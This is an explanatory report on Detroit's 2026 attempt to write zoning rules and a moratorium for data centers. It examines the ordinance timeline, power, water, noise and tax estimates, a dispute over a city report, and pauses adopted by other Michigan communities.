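Planet Detroit's September 1 article on the ordinance mentions no findings from the study group. A report in early fall, even after more than three months of drafting, could have been useful at a hearing, particularly if it covered specific east side sites.

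Speakers at the town hall had already suggested what the rules should cover. Andrew Bashi, a lawyer at the Great Lakes Environmental Law Center, proposed four measures:

- a specific zoning category for data centers;
- a ban on open-loop cooling, in which water passes through the system and is not reused;
- more disclosure by developers and city leaders;
- bonds, which would give the city money to draw on if a developer failed to meet its obligations.

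Tyler Caton, an organizer with Ginger Root, a group focused on Black men, asked for strong enforcement and community involvement, which he said had often been missing in the city's dealings with Stellantis.

The zoning category is the easiest of Bashi's proposals to put in a zoning ordinance. Bonds and disclosure might fit better in the conditions the city attaches to a project's approval.

### What the planners were drafting

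Benson said the draft would define data centers and sort them into tiers. Planning staff were reviewing ordinances from around the country, though Todd told BridgeDetroit that the aim was "a Detroit-specific solution." Other cities were working on the same problem. The New Orleans council asked planners to define data centers and consider how zoning should treat them, according to the city's *City Planning Commission Staff Report* (2026).

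Tiers would let the city treat a server closet and an AI campus differently, which the March resolution did not do. A hypothetical code could allow data centers below 1 megawatt by right in most business districts, allow those between 1 and 50 megawatts only on industrial land and after a hearing, and ban larger ones. The roughly 27-megawatt building that could have fit on Shoemaker Street would then have needed a hearing.

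Todd's remarks to the commission on August 6 suggest that staff were thinking about more than location. "This is not just about permitting a use," he said, but more importantly about "regulating a use." A zoning ordinance could, for instance, limit noise at the property line, set a minimum distance from homes, or require a developer to show how it would cool its servers. News reports do not say which conditions staff were considering.

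On July 21, the council passed Mary Waters' resolution opposing the use of city water to cool AI data centers "without proper monitoring" and reasonable efforts to limit the amount. The resolution is not binding, but it suggests that members may expect the ordinance to include conditions on water use. Bloom was concerned about pollution from data centers that generate their own power, so the draft would also need to cover generators and on-site power plants.

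#### Excluding hyperscale data centers

An explicit ban on hyperscale data centers would apply even if the current obstacles to building them in Detroit were removed. Officials agree that the city lacks the land and the transmission lines for them, but both obstacles could change. Eric Fazzini wrote in his August 5 report to the commission that a hyperscale data center might be possible if it had "an independent power source," such as a new gas or nuclear plant. Companies can also assemble large sites from smaller parcels.

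To write a zoning ordinance, the planners have to define "hyperscale." Todd's threshold of 250 acres would exclude almost no data center that anyone could realistically build in Detroit. The March slides' threshold of 5,000 servers is also awkward, because an operator can replace its servers with fewer, more powerful ones that use more electricity in total.

A limit in megawatts would be more useful. The developer already has to give DTE that figure, and it roughly tracks the heat a site produces and the size of its backup generators. The city would need to specify whether the limit applied to contracted power, actual use or equipment capacity, since a data center may run well below its maximum.

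Excluding only the largest data centers would also be safer in court than excluding all of them, because state law limits bans on a land use. If the code gave smaller data centers a realistic place to locate, the city could argue that it had regulated the use without prohibiting it. That argument would be weak if the conditions were too strict for anyone to meet.

### Counting the data centers already in Detroit

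The planners also lacked a list of the data centers already in the city. According to minutes from the June 12 meeting, Leaphart said that members were "learning that data centers already exist in Detroit." She asked for a list and thought it important to know how much energy and water the sites used and how much noise they made. Todd replied that the commission was still waiting for the information.

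He thought the permitting department might be able to identify some of them. But its records have no category for data centers, and older telephone buildings, substations and utility structures probably appear under other names. Some may be grandfathered, meaning they can continue under older rules because they predate the current ones.

The planners needed to define data centers before they could count them, but Todd said they also needed the count to set sensible thresholds. Too broad a definition could cover every large office with a computer room, while too narrow a definition could miss the telecommunications buildings that most resemble the projects the planners wanted to regulate.

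The city could start with a rough working definition, such as any building where computing equipment uses more than 1 megawatt, and adjust it after seeing the results. DTE could help identify the sites because it knows which customers draw large amounts of power around the clock. It might not be able to name them, but even a count by size and neighborhood would show what a given threshold would cover.

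The count also matters for existing businesses. If the new code barred data centers from a district that already had one, the owner could usually keep operating but might find it harder to expand. A hospital or phone company could discover this only when it applied to add equipment. The planners could avoid the problem with an exemption, but they would have to know who needed it.

Leaphart suggested that the city might also use the list to set limits based on how many data centers already operated, instead of judging each new one in isolation. Four 20-megawatt buildings on neighboring lots can have as many generators as one 80-megawatt building, but each might pass review on its own. A developer could also split a large project to keep every building below the threshold. The tiers Benson described would not prevent either outcome unless the ordinance counted nearby or related sites together.

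### How a text amendment becomes law

Once staff have a draft, it has to go through the planning commission, the council and the mayor.

1. **Notice.** The city publishes notice of a commission hearing at least 15 days in advance.
2. **Commission hearing.** Staff present a report and the public comments. Fazzini (2024), in *Proposed text amendment to Chapter 50 of the 2019 Detroit City Code*, for example, submitted a report on solar power rules the day before a hearing on September 19, 2024.
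3. **Recommendation.** The commission votes on whether to recommend the amendment. It can do so on the day of the hearing if it waives its rule against same-day action, as it did for a zoning map correction in December 2025.
4. **Referral to the council.** The commission sends over the text with its recommendation. In the solar case, Detroit City Planning Commission's *Proposed text amendment to Chapter 50 of the 2019 Detroit City Code* (2024) went to the council on October 10, three weeks after the hearing.
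5. **Council review.** After legal and committee review, the council holds its own public hearing, again with 15 days' notice.
6. **Council vote and mayor's decision.** The usual majority and veto rules for ordinances apply.
7. **Publication.** The city publishes a notice of enactment, as City of Detroit (2026) did for a zoning amendment that covered fencing and landscaping.

The Minneapolis council adopted zoning rules for data centers on November 12, 2026, but the mayor vetoed them. According to the City of Minneapolis' *Data centers*, the council sustained the veto on November 20 and sent a new ordinance to its planning commission the same day. In Detroit, Mayor Sheffield's staff took part in Benson's working group, which may make a veto less likely, but she has not publicly committed to any version of the rules.

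The legal minimums add up to a few weeks, but recent amendments took much longer. The commission scheduled a hearing for June 26, 2025, on new uses for institutional buildings (Jeffrey, 2025, *Zoning Ordinance Text Amendments for Institutional Building Adaptive Reuse*), and the council passed that amendment in November. The Detroit City Planning Commission's *Zoning Ordinance text amendment* (2025) brought housing and parking changes drafted by the mayor's administration to the council's committee. The commission's minutes for December 4, 2025, list these changes and a broader package, the Sixth General Text Amendment, as pending.

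| Amendment | At the planning commission | At the council |
|--|--|--|
| Reuse of institutional buildings | Hearing scheduled for June 26, 2025 | Passed in November 2025 |
| Housing and parking | Recommendation sent October 3, 2025 | Consideration extended to June 2026 |
| Sixth General Text Amendment | Vote on October 3, 2024 | Consideration extended to May 7, 2026 |

A data center ordinance would probably be closest to the first of these in length, but more controversial. It would also have a council member pushing for it, Benson, who in July called it "the top priority of the planning commission right now."

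### Whether the city could meet the December 31 target

Todd had expected to have a status report with draft language by the end of July, but the draft was late. On August 26, Benson told Planet Detroit that the commission would release the language "in the coming weeks."

The council also had less time than the target implies, because it usually takes a long winter recess. In 2025 its last day was November 25, the Tuesday before Thanksgiving, according to the Detroit City Planning Commission's minutes. Detroit City Council's *City Council Winter Recess* shows that the council was not due back until after January 5. In 2021 it also stopped on the Tuesday before Thanksgiving, November 23. If it followed the same pattern in 2026, its last regular chance to vote was November 24, more than five weeks before Benson's deadline.

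The Detroit City Planning Commission's *CPC Meeting Dates* lists meetings on September 17, October 1, October 22, November 5, November 19 and December 3. A hearing on October 1 would have left just enough time for the council to vote before the recess. If the recommendation then took three weeks, as the solar one did, it would have reached the council on October 22. The council could then have given 15 days' notice and held its own hearing in mid-November. To hold the October 1 hearing, the city would have had to publish notice by September 16.

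A hearing on October 22 might have left enough time if the commission had voted the same night and the council had acted immediately. By November 5 it was too late in practice, because the council's notice period alone would have taken nearly all the remaining time. At the pace of the institutional buildings amendment, even a hearing on September 17 would have led to a council vote in February 2027.

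The lack of press coverage suggests that the commission had not held a public hearing on data centers, since a hearing would probably have attracted some. In that case the council almost certainly could not pass the ordinance by December 31. Even if the commission held a hearing and voted on December 3, at its last scheduled meeting of the year, the required notice for a council hearing would run past the middle of December. Members would have to return from recess for a special session to finish in time.

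If the commission instead held its hearing in January 2027 and the council took as long as it did over institutional buildings, the rules would pass around June 2027, 15 months after the March resolution. By then, a halt lasting one year, the maximum James Tate suggested, would have expired, while Benson's two-year halt would have nine months left.

Missing the deadline would not by itself cause much harm, and a few more months would give critics of the process some of the time they wanted. But in the meantime the zoning code would have no rules for data centers, and the city would depend on the administration's informal permit pause.

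## What the city learned about power, land, water, noise and tax revenue

The March resolution asked for a study of grid stability, water consumption, noise pollution, and economic impact versus land use. By early December 2026, two city staff reports had covered parts of this. The Legislative Policy Division's July 22 report covered topics including tax revenue, jobs and community benefits, and Eric Fazzini's report to the planning commission followed on August 5. News searches found no later city study. For much of what the reports left out, officials had to rely on outside research and on what developers had told other communities.

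### Power

DTE indicated that Detroit lacks the 345-kilovolt transmission lines that hyperscale data centers need, according to Planet Detroit's account of the August 5 report. Transmission lines carry bulk electricity to substations, which lower the voltage for local use. A line's power is its voltage times its current, so a 345-kilovolt line can deliver the same power as a 120-kilovolt line with about a third of the current. Heat loss rises with the square of the current, so the same wire would lose only about an eighth as much. Supplying 1 gigawatt at the lower voltage would probably take several lines.

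The missing transmission lines are a serious obstacle, but utilities can extend the grid. Planet Detroit's account gives no cost or timetable for doing so in Detroit. DTE had already contracted to supply 1.4 gigawatts to Saline Township, so Detroit's difficulty seems to be at least partly in getting the power to a site.

The planners noted that a data center with its own gas or nuclear plant might avoid the problem. DTE plans to ask regulators to approve two gas plants totaling 2.1 gigawatts, and a 1-gigawatt site would need a plant nearly half their combined size. The operator would have little or no grid supply to fall back on, so it would also need spare generating units, and it would need land for all the equipment. A gas plant would add pollution in a city that the American Lung Association gave an F for air quality in 2025. Saline Township's settlement with its developer bars on-site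 power plants other than emergency generators, according to the Citizens Research Council of Michigan, and Detroit could write a similar rule.

A mid-sized data center might not need the 345-kilovolt lines. Solstice Data proposed a 26-megawatt data center in Allen Park, a suburb southwest of Detroit, but the planning commission rejected it. Allen Park's building director had said the project would not require a new substation, Planet Detroit reported. Solstice has described the project as part of a "cluster of data centers" planned for Metro Detroit, so at least one company is interested in sites of this size.

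Detroit's planners would therefore benefit more from knowing DTE's spare capacity at each substation in the city than from knowing that DTE cannot supply a gigawatt. Searches found no published figures for that capacity.

#### Whether a data center would cause outages

The resolution's first subject was grid stability. The Citizens Research Council says fears that data centers will cause blackouts are mostly misplaced. Hyperscale sites usually connect directly to the transmission grid, while homes get their power from local distribution lines, where most residential outages begin. Regulators and grid operators would almost certainly refuse to connect a data center that risked causing a power shortage.

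The research council is more concerned about large data centers disconnecting from the grid without warning, which sometimes happens when the voltage on a transmission line surges. If several disconnect at once, demand drops suddenly, and grid operators have to rebalance supply within moments to avoid a wider failure.

This reasoning is reassuring about a 1-gigawatt campus but applies less well to Detroit, where a 20-megawatt building might connect through a local substation that also serves homes. The condition of that substation would then matter. The research council also thinks data centers probably shifted some of their costs to other customers in the past, though it attributes only a fraction of recent rate increases to them.

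### Land

Google concluded in a filing with state environmental regulators that the 38-acre Packard Plant site was too small for its 1-gigawatt project. The company had some reason to stress the site's drawbacks, since applicants for wetland permits generally have to explain why they cannot build elsewhere. But its conclusion is easy to believe, because fitting 1 gigawatt on 38 acres would require about 26 megawatts an acre, more than seven times the density planned in Van Buren Township.

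Google's plan for about 1 gigawatt on 282 acres, or 3.5 megawatts an acre, gives a rough idea of what Detroit's sites could hold. At that density, the 14.4 acres on Shoemaker Street would hold about 50 megawatts and the Packard site about 135. The Saline Township project's density would give lower estimates if calculated over the whole 575-acre site, and higher ones if calculated over only the 250 acres under development. The 250-acre figure comes from Public Sector Consultants' *Economic Impacts and Policy Considerations for Data Center Development in Michigan* (2026).

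| Basis for the estimate | Megawatts per acre | Shoemaker Street (14.4 acres) | Packard Plant (38 acres) |
|--|--|--|--|
| Saline Township, whole site | 2.4 | 35 MW | 91 MW |
| Van Buren Township | 3.5 | 50 MW | 135 MW |
| Saline Township, developed land only | 5.5 | 80 MW | 210 MW |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. A large campus has room for ponds, access roads and open land that a city site might not need. But a substation and the required distance from neighbors take up a larger share of a small site. A developer could also build upward, which is more attractive where land is scarce.

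The equipment inside makes an even bigger difference to power demand. Planet Detroit has put the size of Google's Van Buren project at 800,000 square feet. If that is still its size, its 1 gigawatt works out to 1,250 watts per square foot, about eight times the density behind the earlier estimate of 27 megawatts for a building on Shoemaker Street. Filled with AI servers at Google's density, the Shoemaker building would draw about 226 megawatts. A developer there would probably reach the limit of the site's power connection long before running out of land.

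The officials who said Detroit has no land for hyperscale data centers were right about campuses like Google's, but either of these sites could hold a data center far larger than most in Michigan. Public Sector Consultants estimated that about 42 of the 53 Michigan data centers in one directory use 1 to 5 megawatts. The firm also recommended that the state encourage data centers on former industrial land by offering grants or helping to combine parcels. That policy would make Detroit's vacant factory sites more attractive to developers.

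### Water

A data center's water use depends mainly on how it gets rid of heat. In an evaporative system, water absorbs heat from the servers, and some of it turns to vapor in a cooling tower. The operator must replace the evaporated water, which does not return directly to the river or sewer. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator also drains some of it, a process called blowdown.

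A closed-loop system circulates the same liquid between the servers and outdoor equipment that cools it with air. It needs water for the initial fill and occasional maintenance but consumes almost none from day to day. Its chillers and fans use more electricity and can add to the noise.

Van Buren Township estimates that Google's data center would use 2 million to 3.6 million gallons of water a day. At the same rate per megawatt, a 50-megawatt data center in Detroit would need 100,000 to 180,000 gallons a day, about as much as 330 to 600 households use. A city water system could probably supply that much, but the pipes and sewers around a particular site might need work. The city has not published an assessment of those pipes and sewers for any potential data center site.

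#### The July 21 resolution

The title of Mary Waters' resolution refers to opposing "the usage of water resources for data centers," but Whitaker's text opposes only "unmitigated" use. A company that installed a closed-loop system and reported its water use could probably meet that standard.

The resolution also concedes that data centers are unlikely to cause the water shortages seen elsewhere in the country, because the region has so much water. Its stronger arguments concern wastewater. Several data centers close together could overload treatment plants. Warm discharges can reduce the oxygen in a river and encourage algae. Blowdown, the water drained from cooling systems to limit mineral buildup, may contain heavy metals, corrosion inhibitors, chemicals that kill microbes, and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial compounds.

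The Citizens Research Council is less concerned about pollution. It found that a data center poses no greater threat than other industrial or commercial buildings, as long as regulators enforce existing law. It agrees that water shortages are unlikely, because Michigan generally has plenty of water. Power plants that supply data centers also use water, but electricity generation in Michigan consumes about half as much as it did in 2020, largely because coal use has declined.

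The two documents differ more on how common water-based cooling is. According to the resolution, the "vast majority" of data centers use it, while the research council notes that many use closed loops. Some of the difference may be in definitions, since a closed loop can also contain water. An ordinance could avoid the confusion by limiting water consumption, whatever the cooling technology.

The council expects "reasonable efforts" to save water. It did not define the phrase, but the resolution lists several methods: treated wastewater instead of drinking water, closed-loop or "waterless" cooling, repeated reuse on site, and public real-time monitoring. Saline Township went further with a settlement that prohibits evaporative cooling and limits water to uses such as restrooms, maintenance and fire suppression. The developer must also install monitoring wells and pay for any effect on neighbors'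 groundwater.

State tax law could complicate a limit on data centers' use of city water. The sales and use tax exemption for large data centers includes a municipal water requirement, which Public Sector Consultants suggested relaxing for projects that use very little water. Under the current rule, even a large project that cooled its servers with air would probably have to connect to Detroit's system to get the exemption, though the connection would let the city meter its water use.

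### Noise

Detroit may have less evidence of its own about noise than about any of the other subjects, although the Citizens Research Council considers noise the most worrying local effect of data centers. Backup generators are the loudest equipment, but they rarely run. Most complaints are about the continuous low drone of cooling and electrical equipment, which neighbors often say they can feel as well as hear. The drone continues through the night, when other industrial sites tend to be quieter.

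Cities usually limit noise in decibels at the property line. The scale is logarithmic, so a 10-decibel increase means ten times the sound power, which people generally hear as about twice as loud. Allen Park's limit is 60 decibels, while Saline Township's settlement sets it at 55, even when emergency generators are running. At the same distance, a site in Allen Park is therefore allowed to emit about three times as much sound power as one in Saline Township.

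Allen Park's limit uses A-weighted decibels, written dB(A), which discount low frequencies because human hearing is less sensitive to them. The discount can hide the low-frequency noise that bothers data centers' neighbors. It is about 26 decibels at 63 hertz, a deep hum, so a hum measuring 75 decibels counts as only 49 dB(A) and passes either community's limit. A second limit in C-weighted decibels, which hardly discount that frequency, would catch it.

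Solstice's April 30 noise study for Allen Park predicted that the data center, including its 12 backup generators, would stay within 60 dB(A) at the property lines. The planning commission still found that the study did not show the company would prevent a noise nuisance, Planet Detroit reported. The site was near homes and a high school. Both findings can be right, because a steady drone can bother people even when it stays within an A-weighted limit.

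The study was also a forecast, because the building did not exist. Detroit could require developers to measure the noise again after opening and fix any excess. It could also restrict generator tests, as in Saline Township, where the operator may test its generators only in daylight and no more than once a week.

Existing data centers would be good places to collect local evidence. The city had no definitive list of them in July, but the research council's report identifies one in Detroit, run by the internet company Cogent. City staff could measure the sound there at night and compare it with the level on similar streets nearby. Searches found no sign that they had done so.

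Measurements would also help the city consider the combined effect of several data centers, as Erma Leaphart suggested. Each doubling of the number of equally loud sources adds 3 decibels, so four buildings that each just met a 60-decibel limit at the same spot would together produce about 66 decibels there. A rule that applied the limit to each building separately would allow this.

### Tax revenue

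The Legislative Policy Division estimated that a 1-gigawatt data center could bring the city $107 million in property tax over 20 years. That averages $5.35 million a year, or about 0.4% of the $1.43 billion in recurring general fund revenue that the City of Detroit (2026) forecast for the fiscal year that began in July. Between September and February, the city had raised that forecast by $8.68 million, more than the data center's estimated average annual property tax.

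A more basic problem is that the estimate describes a project for which Detroit has neither the land nor the transmission lines. Council members needed an estimate for a data center of perhaps 20 to 100 megawatts.

Planet Detroit did not report which taxes the division counted or whether it assumed an abatement, and searches found no public copy of the July 22 report. A rough calculation suggests what the division may have assumed. Michigan taxes new property on half its market value, and Detroit's rate for city operations has been about 20 mills in recent years, or $20 per $1,000 of taxable value. The owner of a building and land worth $1 billion would therefore owe the city about $10 million a year. If the city halved the tax for the first 12 years, the average over 20 years would be about $7 million a year.

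That is fairly close to $5.35 million, so the estimate is plausible if the division counted only land and buildings and allowed for an abatement. The estimate would be very low if the division had also counted the servers. The Citizens Research Council estimates that the chips alone in Saline Township could cost more than $50 billion, but state law exempts most business equipment of this kind from property tax. A replacement charge usually applies, though the state can waive it too.

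Detroit's new zoning rules could also affect who qualifies for the exemption, which the research council describes as covering equipment on land zoned for industrial use. Allowing data centers only in industrial districts would keep them away from many homes, but it might also help their owners qualify. News reports do not show whether planners have considered this.

#### Why other estimates are so different

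Other projects' estimates vary enormously when divided by the power they would use.

| Estimate | Size | Annual property tax | Per megawatt |
|--|--|--|--|
| Detroit's Legislative Policy Division, to the city | 1,000 MW | $5.35 million on average | $5,350 |
| Saline Township, to the township | 1,383 MW | $1.6 million on average through 2039 | About $1,160 |
| Solstice Data, to Allen Park | 26 MW | $6.2 million to $7.4 million | About $238,000 to $285,000 |

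Saline Township's figure is low because its tax rate is under 2 mills and the project has an abatement. It is still a large sum for a township that collected $754,000 in property tax in 2025. Detroit's rate is about ten times higher, but the same building would hardly change the city's much larger budget.

Solstice's estimate per megawatt is more than 40 times the division's. The company may have included its servers or assumed no abatement, but even then the figure looks high. Public Sector Consultants cites an average construction cost of $9.5 million per megawatt, which would make a 26-megawatt data center worth about $247 million. To collect $6.2 million a year on half that value, a city would have to charge 50 mills. That is close to the combined rate of all taxing bodies in Saline Township, including the schools and the county, so Solstice may have counted money that would not go to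 the city.

Michigan Chronicle's *Will Data Centers Revive Michigan Cities or Exploit Them?* quotes Tyler Marie Theile, chief operating officer of the consulting firm Anderson Economic Group, as saying that a small data center with about 25 workers can bring its municipality more than $1.1 million a year. This estimate may be a better guide for Detroit than a 1-gigawatt example, but the article does not give the data center's size in megawatts, so its revenue per megawatt is unknown.

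Scaling down the division's figure gives about $270,000 a year in revenue from a 50-megawatt project, while scaling up Solstice's lower figure gives $12 million. The second estimate is much less believable, but neither is good enough for a decision about an abatement. Public Sector Consultants, in a report for business groups, also found it difficult to work out how much property tax a given data center will pay, and recommended that the State Tax Commission publish guidance.

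#### Abatements and payments to the community

Michigan cities can halve the property tax on a new industrial project for up to 12 years. The Citizens Research Council advises caution in granting this abatement to hyperscale projects, whose developers can afford the full rate and care more about land and power lines. But it also says abatements can be useful in bargaining. A city could make the tax break depend on meeting noise limits, for instance, and withdraw it if the operator broke them.

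A city can also negotiate direct payments. Saline Township's settlement includes $8 million for fire departments and $2 million each for farmland preservation and a community fund. The $12 million total is more than two years of the property tax that the division projected for Detroit, and it does not depend on the building's value. The developer must also provide a bond of up to $10 million for demolition if it abandons the site.

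Detroit also taxes income, at 2.4% for residents and 1.2% for people who only work in the city. The research council assumed that a hyperscale data center would employ 60 permanent workers earning a total of $3.6 million a year, on which they would pay Detroit at most $86,400. Construction would bring in much more for a short time. The research council assumed $600 million in new construction wages, on which the city would collect between $7.2 million and $14.4 million, depending on where the workers lived. A mid-sized project would produce only a fraction of this.

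### Jobs and the cost of creating them

Researchers mostly agree that data centers create many construction jobs and few permanent ones, but they disagree about how few. The Citizens Research Council puts the number of on-site jobs at 10 to 50 for small and medium data centers and fewer than 100 for even the largest. The Switch campus near Grand Rapids, Michigan's biggest operating data center, reported 26 jobs in 2023, with average pay of $58,000. The campus had a capacity of 10 megawatts then and has since grown to more than 300 megawatts.

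Public Sector Consultants is more optimistic about large sites, writing that a data center above 500 megawatts can employ hundreds of people. It cites a projection of 450 permanent jobs in Saline Township, but that number comes from Oracle, which will be the site's only tenant and benefits from a high estimate. The research council's range is the better guide until the Saline site opens because it is based on completed data centers, where most of the promised jobs were not created.

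The two reports agree more closely on the data centers Detroit might actually get. Public Sector Consultants estimates that a site of 1 to 5 megawatts would employ 8 to 15 people. Solstice promised 30 permanent jobs and 200 temporary ones in Allen Park.

Their estimates of jobs elsewhere in the economy differ more. Public Sector Consultants cites a Virginia legislative study that found 2.4 additional jobs for each job operating a data center. Theile's figures imply more than four. The research council doubts that these effects are large, because a finished data center buys little locally and its replacement chips come from overseas. Virginia also has a much bigger cluster of data centers than Detroit could expect, so its experience may not apply to Detroit.

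The resolution's fourth subject weighs economic impact against land use. Thirty permanent jobs on the 14.4 acres on Shoemaker Street would be about two an acre. The research council contrasts data centers with factories, where an equally large investment can create hundreds of direct jobs. But that alternative exists only if a manufacturer wants to build on the site. Many lots in Detroit could realistically stay empty for the next ten years, and on those, two jobs an acre and some tax revenue are worth having.

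Michigan is short of electricians and some other skilled construction workers, and data center developers may pay premiums of up to 30% to finish quickly. That is good for the workers, but the research council warns that it can delay apartments, factories and hospitals or make them more expensive. Developers in Detroit already compete with the Saline and Van Buren projects for workers, so the city could face some of these delays and higher prices even without hosting a large data center.

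The state's tax exemption is the largest possible public cost. The research council estimates that the Saline project's cost could reach $55 billion including chips, and the 6% sales and use tax on that amount would be $3.3 billion. The council does not count this as lost revenue because it thinks the project would not have come to Michigan without the exemption. The state could lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year on data centers that would have come anyway.

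### The dispute over the July 22 report

On July 30, Andrew Bashi of the Great Lakes Environmental Law Center sent the council a letter accusing the Legislative Policy Division of plagiarism and of relying on industry-friendly sources. Two weeks earlier, his organization had signed the letter asking Sheffield for a moratorium, so it was not a neutral reviewer. But several of his points are easy to check, and Planet Detroit confirmed some of the copying.

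The first three paragraphs of the division's conclusion, which make up most of it, are identical to text in the Citizens Research Council's report. They have no quotation marks, only a footnote at the end of the third paragraph. Parts of the sections on jobs and community benefits are also copied. Bashi's letter called the result a "private organization's conclusions relabeled as LPD's own."

David Whitaker, the division's director, replied that the division had credited the source in footnotes and directed readers to it, though he accepted that quoting certain passages would have been correct. The research council's president, Eric Lupher, was not very upset. His organization lets others reprint its work if they cite it, and he said the division had mostly done so. He thought the division could have avoided the complaint by explaining in the report's introduction that it was a compilation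 of recent research.

The copying matters more because the division left out the research council's reservations. Lupher agreed with Bashi that the report presented only the positive side of the research council's analysis of construction jobs, "without any indication that material was omitted." He added that this often happens when people draw on longer reports. The original analysis includes the shortage of skilled workers and possible delays to other buildings, which would concern council members in a city short of good housing.

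Bashi also objected to two studies that business interests had paid for. The utility Consumers Energy commissioned one from a firm that Planet Detroit calls Anderson Consulting Group, which is probably Theile's firm. The Michigan Chamber Foundation and the Detroit Regional Chamber commissioned the other from Public Sector Consultants. In March, the Michigan Chamber helped start a group that promotes data centers, and the Detroit chamber is a member.

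This is a good reason to check the studies' figures, but not to ignore them. Public Sector Consultants acknowledges that a typical data center employs few people, criticizes nondisclosure agreements, and reports that only a third of people polled were initially open to a data center within 25 miles of their homes. The problem was more a lack of balance, since Planet Detroit's account mentions no comparable study from an environmental or consumer group among the division's main sources.

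The weakest citations may be three footnotes to the "AI internet," which presumably means AI-generated search summaries. The division warned in the report that this source is "subject to omissions and errors." Whitaker said staff had used it because it often summarizes various sources on a topic. Coleman Young II had suggested in March that ChatGPT could answer the council's questions in two minutes. AI systems can be useful for finding documents, but these footnotes show a drawback of relying on them for answers, because readers cannot check a footnote that does not identify a document.

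### Whether the council got its comprehensive study

The material available by early December falls short of the "comprehensive study" the council requested. Whitaker told Planet Detroit that the July report was not meant as an exhaustive study of the financial effects on Detroit, and that his division lacked the expertise for a detailed analysis. The resolution had not assigned his staff the study or provided money for it, so it would be unfair to blame them for not producing one.

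The evidence is also uneven. Officials had good reasons to believe that a 1-gigawatt campus would not fit in Detroit. That question worried residents most but was probably the least urgent for planners. Officials knew much less about a 50-megawatt building on old industrial land. To assess one, they would need DTE's spare capacity by area, the condition of nearby water and sewer lines, nighttime noise measurements, and a tax estimate with stated assumptions.

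The city already knows enough to adopt rules that restrict evaporative cooling, limit low-frequency noise and require a hearing for larger projects. An ordinance can also make each developer pay for studies of its own site. But the city would need engineers to check those studies, as Allen Park's experience with the noise study suggests, and outside help with the financial part.

Outside research also gives Detroit a reason to treat small data centers differently. The Citizens Research Council recommends judging projects case by case and considers moratoriums that cover small, traditional data centers unnecessary and potentially harmful to local businesses. The March resolution asked for a moratorium that would cover them. The group published its findings three months later, so the City Council could not have used them at the time, but planners could use them to set the ordinance's tiers.

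## How other Michigan communities paused data centers

At least 27 Michigan communities had active moratoriums on February 27, 2026, less than three weeks before Detroit's vote, according to WKAR's *Michigan Data Center Tracker* (2026). Most had chosen pauses of six months or a year. Detroit's council sought a two-year pause, longer than nearly all the others, and asked the mayor for it instead of imposing it.

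### How many communities have paused

Around the end of January, BridgeDetroit reported that at least 19 Michigan communities had passed or proposed a data center moratorium. By June 29, at least 52 had enacted one, according to Michigan Public. That is the latest press count found, but some of those moratoriums have probably expired, and other communities have since adopted their own. *Richland Township approves temporary bans on new data centers* (Penn, 2026) reported one in Kalamazoo County in November, and *Alpena Township approves one-year data center moratorium* (The Alpena News, 2026) reported another in northern Michigan later that month.

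News counts probably miss most moratoriums. In spring 2026, the University of Michigan's Center for Local, State, and Urban Policy (CLOSUP) surveyed 1,328 local governments (French, 2026, *Survey*). CLOSUP's *Does jurisdiction have a moratorium* shows that 39% had a moratorium and 33% were considering one. In the questionnaire, *Local Government Fiscal Tracking Survey* (2026), CLOSUP told officials to skip the question if their government does not plan or zone, so 39% is not a share of all local governments. But even if only half of the 1,328 answered, roughly 260 had a moratorium, five times the press count.

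Officials may have used the word "moratorium" loosely. After March 17, someone answering for Detroit could reasonably have said that the city had one or that it was considering one. The survey also counted any data center over 10,000 square feet as large-scale, which would include buildings much smaller than a typical supermarket.

Among officials who described their community as urban, 74% reported a moratorium, compared with 32% of rural officials. Yet French reported that urban officials were also more likely to agree that the benefits of data centers outweighed the costs (40%, compared with 12% of rural officials). A moratorium is therefore weak evidence that a community wants to keep data centers out. Larger governments may just have the planners and lawyers to write one.

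WKAR listed 25 of the February moratoriums. Twelve lasted six months or 180 days, and nine lasted a year. Two began with terms shorter than six months, one had no confirmed length, and only Manchester Township, in Washtenaw County, had chosen two years. Ten of the 24 with known lengths were longer than the two to six months that Detroit's planners had described as typical.

### Seven pauses compared with Detroit's request

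The table shows how much the pauses varied in form and in what prompted them. All dates are in 2026 unless another year appears.

| Community | Adopted | Legal form | Length | Project pending? | What followed |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Mason | Jan. 6 | Not reported | 28 days | No | The city adopted a new zoning district and lifted the pause |
| Pontiac | Jan. 21 | Not reported | 6 months at first, now to January 2027 | Not reported | Rules unfinished in late September |
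| South Lyon | Feb. 10 | Ordinance | 12 months | One in neighboring Lyon Township | Due to end in February 2027 |
| Wixom | March 24 | Resolution | 6 months | Not stated by the city | Draft rules reached the council in July; a legal challenge |
| Lansing | July | Ordinance | 182 days | No, the developer had withdrawn | Council members planned to write rules by Jan. 25, 2027 |
| Garfield Township | Aug. 25 | Vote under a new township procedure | 1 year | Yes, a small one | Project on hold |
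| Alpena Township | November | Ordinance | 1 year | Not reported | Too recent to tell |
| **Detroit** | March 17 | Request to the mayor | 2 years requested | A bid for city land | Informal permit pause |

#### Lansing

The company Deep Green proposed a data center in downtown Lansing that needed a rezoning, but withdrew the proposal in April after months of debate. Council Member Ryan Kost drafted a moratorium the same month, and the council passed it 7-1 in July, Nelson reported.

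With Deep Green gone, no company could easily argue that Lansing had adopted its moratorium to block that company's application. Gibraltar is more open to that argument because it acted while an application was pending. Lansing also acted by ordinance.

Council Member Trini Pehlivanoglu said the city could not promise to keep data centers out but would use the pause to define them and draft regulations. "I prefer to not build the plane while I'm flying it," she said. Scott Benson had given much the same reason in Detroit four months earlier, but he asked for a pause about four times as long.

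#### Wixom

On November 18, 2025, Wixom's city council told the planning commission to review the zoning ordinance, and the commission discussed data centers at four meetings before the council adopted the moratorium. The commission held a public hearing on June 29 and sent its recommended rules to the council for July 14, according to the City of Wixom.

That took just under eight months in a city of about 17,000 people. Detroit's commission began drafting in June. If it took as long, its rules would reach the council around February 2027.

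The draft would allow data centers only in two industrial districts and an industrial research district, and each data center would need a public hearing and the planning commission's review. Developers would have to study noise, verify that utilities had enough capacity, keep a minimum distance from homes and plan for the building's closure. Server rooms that serve another business on the same site would be exempt, but Detroit's resolution has no such exemption. The city's summary includes no size threshold, so even a small data center would probably need a hearing if it was the main use of its site.

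*Wixom residents to weigh in on data center ordinance* (Burney, 2026) reported that the Wixom council would consider the rules on July 14. Searches did not find the outcome.

Wixom's moratorium also ran into legal trouble. Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Local Government Considerations in Hyperscale Data Center Development* (2026) cites the city when it warns that overly broad moratoriums invite lawsuits, but it does not describe the case. The moratorium covers any data center, and the council adopted it by resolution, a form that the companies suing Gibraltar object to.

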